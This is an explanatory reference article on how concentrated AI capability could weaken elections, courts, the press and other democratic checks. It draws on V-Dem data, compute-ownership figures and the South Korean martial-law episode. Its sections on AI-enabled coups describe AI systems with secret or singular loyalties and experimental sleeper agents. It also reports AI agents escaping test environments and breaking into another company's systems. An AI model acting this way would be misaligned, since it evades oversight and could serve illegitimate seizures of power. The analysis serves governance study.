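# Institutional Safeguards for Democratic Contestation When AI Concentrates Power

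## What contestation is and how AI can concentrate power

Democratic contestation is organised opposition that has a real chance of changing what power holders do or removing them. It includes opposition parties campaigning for office, citizens suing a ministry, reporters publishing what a company wanted to keep secret, and workers striking. All of them depend on checks, which are institutions or practices that can block, expose, punish or replace a power holder.

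These checks developed when governments and companies needed many people to carry out anything large. Artificial intelligence (AI) could reduce that dependence, and a few firms own most of the equipment that runs the most capable AI systems. Researchers in political science and AI policy have begun to ask what would happen to elections, courts, the press and unions if a government, a company or an alliance of the two had much better AI than everyone else. Some of their worries concern things that elected governments already do with older tools, while others concern AI systems that do not exist yet.

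### Opposition that can win

Political scientists owe the term "contestation" largely to the American theorist Robert Dahl. *Polyarchy* (Dahl, 1971) uses it in its plain English sense of disputing, challenging or vying, which includes litigation. Dahl began from the idea that a democratic government keeps responding to its citizens' preferences and treats citizens as equals. He argued that for this to happen in a large country, its institutions must guarantee eight things: freedom to form and join organisations, freedom of expression, the right to vote, eligibility for office, the right of leaders to compete for support, alternative sources of information, free and fair elections, and institutions that make policy depend on votes.

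Dahl then noticed that regimes differ on these guarantees in two ways that can vary independently. One is public contestation, or how far opponents of the government can organise and compete in the open. The other is inclusiveness, the share of the population that has a right to take part. Britain had vigorous public contestation by the end of the eighteenth century, but only a tiny fraction of its people could vote. When Dahl was writing, Switzerland still barred women from national elections. The Soviet Union gave everyone a vote but allowed almost no opposition, a type of regime Dahl called an inclusive hegemony. He coined the word "polyarchy" for countries that score high on both, because he thought no large country was fully democratic. He counted about two dozen inclusive polyarchies among the 140 nominally independent states of 1969.

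A government that used AI to watch its opponents and swamp their messages would not need to take away anybody's vote. Contestation would decline while the right to vote stayed as broad as before, as in the Soviet case. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (Jackson and Woolley, 2025) lists a similar long-term risk, that AI may speed up the concentration of wealth and power until only a façade of democracy remains.

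Adam Przeworski, a political scientist at New York University, offers a shorter test. In *Democracy*, a chapter first published in 1991, Przeworski (2012) wrote that "democracy is a system in which parties lose elections." His later *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* defines a regime as democratic if and only if people are free to choose and remove governments. He has defended this minimal standard against richer ones. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, he took it from the philosopher Karl Popper, who valued democracy as the only system that lets citizens get rid of a government without bloodshed.

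The test is easy to apply once an incumbent loses and leaves. Until then it is of little use, because a popular government that keeps winning looks much like one that could never lose, at least from outside. Przeworski's account of why losers accept defeat is more useful for thinking about AI. In his account, they comply because they expect the same institutions to give them another chance later. If one side gained a lead in capability that made every future contest unwinnable for the other, losers would no longer expect that chance and would have much less reason to accept the result.

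The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks the electoral definition is too thin. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) points out that people began to use "democracy" in this purely electoral sense only in the middle of the nineteenth century. The American founders wanted elected representatives but rejected "democracy", which they took to mean rule by an assembly of all. Pettit draws on the Greek *demokratia*, a system in which citizens have substantial and equal power, and defines democracy by the goal of empowering ordinary people. In his wider work, he compares citizens to authors and editors. As voters, they indirectly author what government does. Between elections, they act more like editors and can challenge government decisions and force revisions through a court, an ombudsman, a public inquiry or a protest.

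The editorial view includes most of the checks that an electoral definition treats as secondary. It also covers decisions that will not determine an election's outcome, such as a benefits office's refusal to pay one family.

### Who does the checking

A government is accountable, in the usual academic sense, when it has to justify how it uses its power and may face penalties for using it badly. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2017) presents indices of accountability for virtually every country from 1900 on, and divides accountability into three types according to who holds the government to account. Vertical accountability is accountability to citizens, above all to voters, who can remove the government from office. Horizontal accountability is accountability to other parts of the state, such as courts that strike down decrees, legislatures that refuse funding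 and auditors who trace spending. Diagonal accountability is pressure from the media and civil society, including newspapers, campaign groups and unions.

Newspapers and campaign groups can seldom overrule or remove anyone. They inform voters, bring cases to court and give legislators material for difficult questions. Unions can also stop work. The three kinds of accountability therefore depend on one another. An auditor's report has little effect if newspapers are afraid to print it, and a court cannot rule if nobody can find out enough to sue.

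The indices describe governments and fit companies only loosely. Directors, investors, regulators, courts, customers and employees can restrain the chief executive of an AI company, but voters cannot dismiss that executive. Voters influence the company indirectly, through the laws their representatives pass. This leaves a gap in accountability to voters when a company does work the state used to do.

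### Power, and when its concentration becomes extreme

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. On this definition, power is concentrated when one actor or a small group can get its way over the resistance of most others. Concentration is a matter of degree, and existing dictatorships and monopolies already have a good deal of it. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people now live in countries without free and fair elections, but no single company takes in as much as 1% of world output.

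Stead and Hobbs call a case "extreme" only if AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

An actor might acquire such power by having AI models that others lack. The gap could open slowly, as one laboratory or country adds to its lead, or quickly, if AI that improves AI sets off a burst of progress in one place. It could also open overnight, if someone steals the systems, seizes them by force or gives them hidden loyalties. Another way to gain power is to control chips and data centres. Stead and Hobbs add that even if everyone has the same AI, one actor could gain more from it because of what it already holds. They give the example of a government with a large security service.

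Stead and Hobbs say disempowerment can be political, economic, coercive or epistemic (control over what people can know). Entrenchment is about why the losers could not regain power. Rulers and company heads might no longer need the officials, directors, workers and soldiers who have restrained them until now. A lead in AI might compound until no rival could catch up. Society might come to depend on systems it could not switch off. Stead and Hobbs also list values lock-in, in which the values developers put into AI systems might stay the same even as leaders die and opinions change.

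The framework is useful for sorting scenarios but does not estimate how likely they are. It has two weaknesses for anyone who wants to protect a particular institution. Stead and Hobbs set no threshold for "severely" or "entrenched", and observers could confirm entrenchment only after attempts to reverse it had failed. The bar is also very high. A government could use AI to wreck a country's electoral commission or labour movement, depriving its people of a check on power, without meeting the definition.

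Suppose one company supplies the AI system that a country uses to assess taxes, keep the electoral roll and direct police patrols. This case helps to separate four things that writing on the subject often conflates.

If the company wins every contract and then triples its prices, it has market dominance. That is expensive for the public, but a competition authority can still act against it and the legislature can still pay for an alternative. If the elected government has the system look for technical grounds to strike opposition supporters off the roll, and its majority in parliament bars courts from reviewing the results, that is backsliding, the step-by-step removal of checks by an elected government, often by legal means. A coup, an illegitimate seizure of power, would occur if the head of government lost the election, refused to leave, and used the system to command the police and shut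 the winners out of the ministries. It would be an AI-enabled coup because AI would be doing work that once needed many human supporters. The country might also lose control of the system without anyone intending it, as officials approved its recommendations year after year until none of them could run the tax office without it. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

Backsliding is by far the most familiar of the political dangers. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) reports that autocracies now outnumber democracies by 91 to 88, the first time in twenty years that democracies have been the smaller group, and that almost 40% of the world's people live in countries moving towards autocracy. Przeworski, however, said in *Professor Przeworski*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, that he does not believe there is a worldwide crisis of democracy, and warned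 against confusing polarisation and the rise of new right-wing parties with collapse. Part of this disagreement probably comes from definitions, since someone who asks only whether incumbents can still lose will find more healthy democracies than someone who also assesses courts and newspapers. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that a slide from democracy all the way to dictatorship is also rare, so anyone who predicts that AI will cause either has to explain what AI would change.

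### Who holds AI capability now

Stead and Hobbs illustrate the concentration of AI hardware with three figures, which need some care because the underlying data measure slightly different things.

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market in the first quarter of 2026 at 83% by value. Value is hard to compare across companies because some design chips for their own use. The database counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, but Google's at the lower price Google is estimated to pay its suppliers. This tends to make Nvidia's share of the money larger than its share of the computing power.

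Their second figure is that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. This probably comes from a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, which placed 92% of manufacturing capacity for chips below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 8% in South Korea. (The nanometre label marks a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer.) Later figures give Taiwan a smaller share. Tom's Hardware gives South Korea 31% of this capacity in 2022, which leaves about 69% for Taiwan, and reports a forecast of 47% for Taiwan in 2032. The United States had none in 2022 and should reach 28% by 2032, according to SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024). TSMC may still make 90% of the very newest chips, but that narrower claim would need separate data.

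The third figure needs correcting. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Epoch AI estimates that it takes five companies to reach that level, with those three plus Meta and Oracle owning 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs's figure looks more like a statistic about cloud computing in general, which covers computers rented out for any purpose. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three companies at 63% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives 67% for the second quarter of 2026, also from Synergy's data, but the separate shares in the same article (28% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 15% for Google) add up to 63%.

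Even after correction, the concentration is considerable. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together hold just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners, though this excludes smuggled chips and computers they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates these figures from company accounts and analysts' reports.

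The companies that build the leading models are also few, and they overlap only partly with the owners of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. As of early 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google also competes with Anthropic through its own laboratory. Meta has an advanced laboratory too, while those at Microsoft and Amazon appear to be well behind. Among the major independent developers, only xAI owned most of the computing power it used, and SpaceX has since bought the company.

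So a handful of firms could cut off a leading developer's computing power, and a government with legal authority over those firms could do the same or take the machines for itself. This concentration also helps an honest regulator, who has only a few firms to deal with. But the firms are rivals, and owning a large share of the world's chips doesn't give anyone command of a police force. Still, the figures suggest that anyone who wanted exclusive control of advanced AI would have to get it through these firms.

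### Who could gain, and what they would need

A head of government has lawful authority over the police, the army and the civil service. 80,000 Hours describes how that authority could lead to a coup if a country trained its military AI to obey a particular official ahead of the law. The leaders of an AI company lack that authority, but they build the systems that others use and might give those systems secret loyalties. An AI system serving a ministry or an army would then appear to work normally while furthering the company's ends. A foreign state could attempt something similar, or it could hack into military systems to disable them or turn them against their owners.

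An alliance between government and company may be the hardest case for outsiders to contest, because each partner would normally help to check the other. The fictional scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile describes such an alliance. Fearing China, the American government merges the country's AI projects under a secret council of officials and executives. One company takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security software and AI advisers. The company never seizes anything, but its systems draft the proposals and evaluate the options, and within a few years nobody outside can get an unbiased picture of what the council is doing.

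Safeguards against one of these actors can strengthen another. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's image of liberty as a narrow corridor between a state that crushes society and a state too weak to govern it. Very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could give officials unprecedented means of surveillance, or it could shift authority to private actors with better AI than the state has. A law that lets ministers take over an AI company in an emergency protects against the company's executives, but it could also help an ambitious head of government concentrate power.

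How much any of these actors could do depends on the technology. AI systems in late 2026 can write and test software, work for hours on a task with little help, find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and do part of the research used to develop their successors. People still choose the goals of that research and have to step in, and the systems sometimes exceed the limits their operators set. Developers have begun to withhold some of their strongest capabilities from general release. Institutions are slow to adopt even proven tools. Bullock and colleagues cite a fraud-detection system that identified sham companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for following up.

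The strongest scenarios go further and assume that AI will be able to replace most human labour, including soldiers and senior officials. Some also assume that a project could run millions of systems more intelligent than any person. They often assume that automated AI research gives one developer a lead that competitors cannot close, and that hidden loyalties escape testing. None of this is established. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every human task by 2047, but put the automation of every occupation at 2116, which suggests that the forecasts depend heavily on how the question is framed. The profile also explains why power might stay dispersed. The burst of progress may never come or may not last, slower developers may catch up, and competition may keep giving ordinary people access to good models.

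Some of the dangers can arise from AI far less capable than a machine that surpasses every human mind. A head of government who means to ignore a court ruling or an election result might need only AI that could do the work of the particular officials and police officers who would otherwise refuse to cooperate.

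## Why rulers need other people, and what happens when they do not

A president who wants to shut down a parliament can't do it alone. Somebody has to draft the decree, block the gates, fly the helicopters and read the announcement on television, and any of these people may refuse, stall or call a journalist. The cooperation constraint is the limit on a ruler or executive that comes from needing many people to carry out orders. The worry that AI could remove it rests on an argument in five steps:

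1. Rulers and executives need many people's cooperation to do anything large.
2. Those people can refuse, delay or leak.
3. AI could do their work instead.
4. Whoever controls the AI could make it more obedient than the people it replaced.
5. A check that nobody designed would then disappear, even if every law and institution stayed formally in place.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out a detailed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to navigate very rapid AI progress. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a working population. This dependence spreads power through society, even if the dictator doesn't want it to.

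East Germany shows how heavily rulers can depend on other people. Towards the end of the regime, its secret police, the Stasi, employed around 90,000 people and used roughly 190,000 informants to watch a population of about 16 million, according to the economist Lionel Page (2026) in *AI and democracy: friend or foe?* That is about one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. But this dependence can be a weak constraint, since the Stasi did find 280,000 people to do the work. It protects the public only if enough of the people a ruler needs are unwilling to help when they are needed.

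### How many refusals it takes

The more people a plan needs, the more likely someone is to refuse. Suppose a plan needs *n* people, and each refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 1%, a plan that needs 500 people has about a 0.7% chance of meeting no refusal. If machines could do 480 of those jobs, the chance would rise to about 82%, even though the remaining 20 people would be no more willing to take part.

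The formula exaggerates the difference, though. It assumes that a single refusal would stop the plan, which is reasonable for a secret plan that one leak could expose, but much less so for soldiers surrounding a building. With 500 people and a 1% refusal rate, five would refuse on average. If the plan could still work with as many as ten refusals, it would survive about 99% of the time.

Real refusals are also not independent, because people hear the same broadcasts, answer to the same commanders and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that half the time the order looks legitimate and only 0.1% of people refuse, while the other half of the time it looks doomed and 1.9% refuse. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but now all 500 people comply about 30% of the time. For a group of 20, the chance that everyone complies rises only from 82% to 83%. These refusal rates are invented, but in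 general, when people's decisions move together, both unanimous obedience and mass refusal become more likely than if each person decided independently.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why soldiers tend to take the same side in a coup. The book draws on interviews with people who took part in coup attempts in Ghana, and it treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does. An officer who hears that a coup has begun wants to end up on the winning side and to avoid fighting other soldiers. If he would suffer as much for opposing a successful coup as for joining a failed one, he should join once success looks more likely than not, whatever he thinks of the plotters. If the penalty for joining a failed coup is heavier, he will want more confidence that the coup will succeed before he joins.

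Every other officer is making the same calculation, so a widespread belief that the coup will succeed or fail can make it do so. Plotters therefore try to persuade the army that they have already won, often by seizing a broadcasting station and calmly announcing that they control the country. Singh argues that these expectations matter more than the plotters' popularity or the number of troops they start with. Generals have an advantage over junior officers because they can shape expectations through ordinary meetings and orders.

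A weapon that simply obeys its commander will do so regardless of who seems likely to win. Plotters would not have to convince any unit they could automate, and the remaining human officers, seeing machines already in place, might decide that resistance was pointless.

### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared emergency martial law on live television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state and sympathising with North Korea. A military decree then banned political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the media under military control. Yoon had told few people in advance, and most of his ministers learned of the plan only that evening. Several objected.

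South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so 151 of 300 votes would be enough. Police blocked the gates, and special forces began to land by helicopter shortly before midnight. Lawmakers, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over the fence. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the building and asked citizens to come. Inside, aides piled furniture against the doors while soldiers broke windows to get in. Just after 1 a.m., the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Troops soon began to withdraw, and at about 4:30 a.m., some six hours after declaring martial law, Yoon agreed to lift it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following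 April.

The parliamentary vote provided the legal basis for ending martial law. It gave every soldier and official a clear reason to stop and, on Singh's account, a sign of which side was likely to win. But the lawmakers had no force of their own, and Yoon took more than three hours to comply.

The thousands of people who gathered outside the Assembly gave lawmakers more time. Some helped lawmakers over the fence, and others stood in front of military vehicles. Many were filming, so any violence would have become public at once. But they could not have stopped troops who were prepared to fire on them, as South Korean paratroopers had done in Gwangju in 1980.

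The soldiers mostly did not press the attack. An officer at the Capital Defence Command testified that he had withheld clearance for the helicopters to enter restricted airspace, which delayed them by about forty minutes. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon had ordered him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak did not carry out the order, which Yoon denies having given. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun said he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly.

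In its ruling, the Constitutional Court credited the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police carried out their duties. The vote ended martial law, but it probably couldn't have taken place without the delay outside. It is harder to say how much of the soldiers' slowness was reluctance and how much was confusion. Yoon's secrecy meant that fewer people could leak the plan, but also that units went out unprepared.

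If autonomous aircraft and ground robots had obeyed only Yoon, no officer could have withheld a flight clearance or halted at the bridge. The machines might have reached the chamber before 151 lawmakers did. The lawmakers would have had the same constitutional powers, but they might never have had the chance to use them.

### Whether AI could do the work

No army has machines that could have taken over that operation, and Forethought's scenarios depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Forethought estimates that if AI comes to use computation as efficiently as the human brain does, companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. It also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate, which might fall below $1 once factories mass-produce them. These estimates cover quantity and price, but not whether a robot could clear a barricaded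 corridor or an AI system could run a hostile ministry.

Automation might well stay partial, in which case the remaining people would keep some ability to refuse. That is a real reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios, but how much protection it offers depends on who remains. A ruler who needs only 20 people can pick the most loyal ones, and if each of them refuses with probability 0.1%, the chance that all 20 comply is 98%. A plotter also wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. That condition is hard to meet, because the plotters would still face Singh's problem of convincing everyone else to stay in barracks.

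Machines also need people to maintain them, whether by supplying data centres with electricity and spare parts or by repairing drones. These workers could refuse too, but their refusal might come too late. Yoon's attempt lasted six hours, while an electrician who walks out the next morning may have no effect for days. Maintainers may also not know what the machines they service are doing. Over months, they would have much more power, because a ruler can't easily govern with equipment that is breaking down. Scenarios in which a ruler escapes this problem assume that robots also do the maintenance, which would weaken strikes in general.

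### Whom the replacements would obey

Replacing a soldier with a machine removes a check only if the machine is more likely than the soldier to follow a bad order. Forethought identifies three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup: singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty is an AI system's obedience to one person or small group ahead of the law or the institution it serves. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists on being able to direct them as commander-in-chief. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but leave it unclear which comes first when the two conflict. This can happen without anyone planning a coup when the robots enter service.

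An AI's secret loyalty would be hidden from the institution that uses it. A chief executive of an AI company who had replaced human researchers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to the next, until an army bought one of the systems. Researchers have already trained experimental "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. When the report came out in 2025, such deception was basic and easy to discover, and planting it unnoticed in a leading model would have been very difficult because it required so much technical work. Leaders of AI companies therefore also need other people's cooperation, and automating AI research would reduce that need.

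Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable systems. This is dangerous even if no army has deployed AI, because those people could use the systems to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack into military networks. It would also make the other two risks worse. A head of state could ask an AI adviser how to get loyal systems into the army, and a company could hide loyalties that less capable auditors would miss.

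Developers could instead build AI that refuses unlawful orders. Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, and it thinks public scrutiny will create pressure for systems that respect the law, especially in government and the military. But leaders have obvious reasons to want obedience, and a system could be deployed hastily during a war or pandemic, before anyone had decided whether it should refuse unlawful orders.

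It's also difficult to specify what the AI should do. Davidson's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Forethought, 2026) describes a general who commands an autonomous armoured corps and tells the coordinating AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government. He orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam congressional communications and disperse protesters. Almost anyone can see that the AI should refuse. A real plotter would probably ask for something more ambiguous, and Forethought notes that he could use AI to help write the justification. An AI that refused too readily would also be dangerous, because it might fail to defend the country against a real attack.

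Refusal by AI would also differ from refusal by people because copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same order. A plotter with ten thousand robots running the same model would face something closer to one decision than ten thousand independent ones. He could test the order in private, and if the model refused, he could reword the order or have engineers retrain the model. A human officer put through such a test might report it. However, if a model reliably refused, all its copies would refuse at once, whereas no human army can be counted on to refuse as a whole.

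Nobody can take AI's obedience for granted, either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, as Avi Parrack recounts in Forethought's newsletter. AI that ignores its operators' limits would be a risky tool for someone plotting to seize power, but the public could not rely on it to uphold the law.

### Losing influence without a plot

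The same dependence on people could fade without anyone trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies serve their members for two reasons. People steer institutions explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and thought to function, so they have to look after people. The paper calls the second reason implicit alignment, and says its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

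In this account, competition causes the harm. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision falls behind one that lets AI decide faster. Employers and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the switch to AI more necessary. Companies then use their growing wealth to influence law and culture, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People might grow richer for a time while losing their say over what the economy is for. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land or energy because AI systems would outbid them.

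Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment does not require somebody who wants to seize power, or AI that will obey that person for long enough to succeed. Training AI to refuse coup orders would do little to stop it, because no one would give such an order. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Power might end up with a small group of people or with AI systems that no one effectively controls.

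The two dangers could also combine. A government that automated its ministries purely to save money would also remove many of the officials who might later resist a president. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a country that still holds elections, but the winner is whichever candidate offers the most generous material benefits. People are getting rich and don't object. Behind the scenes, a handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everybody else believes.

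The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60% of American national output for more than a century, through several waves of automation. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to compete at nearly every cognitive task. The disagreement is about whether AI will become that capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled while institutions still needed large numbers of people, much of the implicit alignment would survive.

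### AI in the hands of citizens

Citizens can use AI too, and Page thinks it could strengthen them by making knowledge easier to get. A voter could have an AI agent check a minister's claim against the evidence and against what the minister said last year, which now takes time and expertise. He cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to look into political questions became better at telling true information from false. People who used ordinary internet searches improved about as much, so the experiment is evidence that AI can inform voters, but not that it does so better than existing tools.

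In 2016, activists in Brazil launched *Operação Serenata de Amor*, a project that uses software called Rosie to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publish them for anyone to examine. This kind of work once took a great deal of labour, which campaign groups usually lack.

Page also describes the opposite possibility. The Stasi's main limitation was its cost, and AI could let a state assign an agent to every citizen for a fraction of that cost. He cites a study of Chinese government purchases that found local unrest increased demand for facial recognition technology. He says the hopeful version requires AI to serve each individual user, and competition and transparency to stop AI companies from slanting the information it gives people.

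In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Naam (2026) makes a broader case for spreading AI widely. He regards concentration of power as the greatest risk, and wants several competing companies, openly available models, and AI systems that check one another. He says he would reconsider if he believed a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. Forethought accepts part of this reasoning, saying that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because different actors could keep each other in check.

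Equal access to AI would not make citizens equal to a government that also commands an army. A citizen's AI can expose an illegal order, but someone with a weapon still has to refuse to carry it out. In a crisis, citizens' AI might be most useful for showing soldiers and officials quickly and credibly that other people are refusing, as Singh's account suggests it could.

### How likely a seizure is

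Few people have estimated how likely such an extreme concentration of power is. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This is one pseudonymous author's estimate, not an institutional forecast. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the estimate implies only about an 11 or 12% chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control.

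The ranges around the estimate are wide. The estimate combines the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. There is no record of past cases to test the result against. The threshold of 25 people also excludes many outcomes that would alarm supporters of democracy, such as rule by a few hundred officials and executives.

The reasoning about routes is easier to examine than the total. Heads of government account for most of it. The author gives the most weight to two possibilities: that an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, and that the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which could notice it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

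## Assessing which checks are most exposed

When time and money are limited, the choice of which checks to strengthen first should depend on their exposure, meaning how far each would weaken if the actor it restrains had much more AI capability than everyone else. Nobody has observed that situation in a whole country, so the nearest evidence comes from governments that have weakened checks with ordinary tools.

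### What governments attack, and in what order

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of scholars and country experts to rate political institutions worldwide. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026), counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025. V-Dem calls this autocratisation, a term that covers both democracies that backslide and dictatorships that grow harsher.

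The media are the most common target. Government censorship worsened substantially in 32 of the 44 countries, and repression of civil society groups in 30. Election commissions lost autonomy in 25, and legislatures became less likely to investigate the executive in 20. No measure of judicial independence is among the twenty indicators that fell in the most countries.

The checks that governments attack first may differ from those they attack most often. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) compares 31 accountability variables in pairs across 69 such episodes between 1900 and 2021 to work out the general order of decline. Horizontal accountability (courts and legislatures) tended to decline first, then diagonal (the media and civil society), and vertical (mainly elections) last. The order was clearer in countries with little experience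 of democracy and in the most recent wave of cases.

Nord and colleagues are less consistent about which check weakens first. They describe freedom of expression as often the first to decline, but elsewhere place checks and balances among the first targets. Both could be true in different countries. Either way, someone who watches only elections will probably notice the decline late.

In the United States, legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025 on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, and judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The election scores hardly changed, partly because V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in years that have one, so the 2025 election scores describe the 2024 election.

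### How often the decline stops

Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those had become autocracies by 2025. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to autocratise is more likely to break down than to survive.

The figures don't quite support this. They cover only declines that are still under way, so they leave out countries that have recovered and countries such as Russia and Türkiye, where the decline ended in stable autocracy. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only this year or last, so their outcomes are not yet known.

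Eleven countries left the list in the 2026 report. Four, including South Korea and Mauritius, had improved. Five had stopped declining but remained at a lower level of democracy, and two were near V-Dem's threshold. The report also identifies ten current "U-turns", in which a country starts to recover within five years of a decline. Five of these countries, including Poland and Brazil, began recovering before democracy broke down, and three restored democracy after it had broken down, although one of the three, Zambia, has since returned to autocracy. These counts don't give a recovery rate, which would require following every democracy from the start of its decline to the end.

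### What V-Dem's coding can and cannot show

To find these episodes, V-Dem first looks for annual falls of more than 0.01 on its Electoral Democracy Index, which also runs from 0 to 1. If the falls add up to more than 0.1 over several years, V-Dem counts them as an episode and dates it from when the change began. This avoids false alarms but can be slow. Cambodia joined the list only with the 2025 data, for a decline that V-Dem now dates from 2015.

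The electoral index covers elections, expression and association, while a separate index covers courts and legislatures. A government that disabled its courts and auditors and nothing else might therefore never be counted as an episode. The sequence that Sato and colleagues found has the same limitation, because their sample would miss governments that weakened the courts and then stopped. The sample also depends on the coding rules and data. A later version of the study, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), covers one more year but has only 63 episodes.

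Classification is uncertain too. V-Dem's best estimate for the end of 2025 is 87 democracies, but measurement error means the number could be from 74 to 95.

The more serious gap for this assessment is that ratings do not show why a check held. A court may look strong because the police respect it, or because no government has yet tested it. V-Dem also rates governments, so its data are of little use for assessing a company that gains power over a country. The data also cover only governments that needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders.

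### Six questions to ask of each check

The following audit is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has validated it. It begins by naming one actor and describing what that actor might try to do. The next step is to write down, for each check, what it would have to do to stop the attempt, and by when. The check then gets a score from 0 (little exposure) to 2 (heavy exposure) on each of six questions:

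1. Does it rely on human refusal? A tax office protects opposition donors if its inspectors won't open groundless cases. It scores 2 if that protection would vanish once software did the inspectors' work.
2. Does it rely on the state lacking staff to use all its powers? Police can't pursue every breach of every minor law. A protest movement scores 2 if its members are safe mainly because nobody has time to prosecute them.
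3. Can it act as fast as the actor it restrains? It scores 2 if the damage would be done before it could respond.
4. Can it see what that actor is doing? It scores 2 if almost everything it knows comes from the actor.
5. Who enforces its decisions? It scores 2 if the actor commands the people or machines that would have to enforce them.
6. Who pays for it? It scores 2 if the actor could quickly cut off its money.

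The first two questions concern different dangers of automation. A ruler might use AI to replace officials who would refuse an order, or to expand a force that is willing to obey but too small.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a parallel to the questions about speed and sight. It describes control as a repeated loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail if information arrives late or if whoever is in control lacks the time or reach to respond. The paper discusses control in general, but an auditor who receives the accounts a year late has the same problem.

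### How the audit compares with seven threat models

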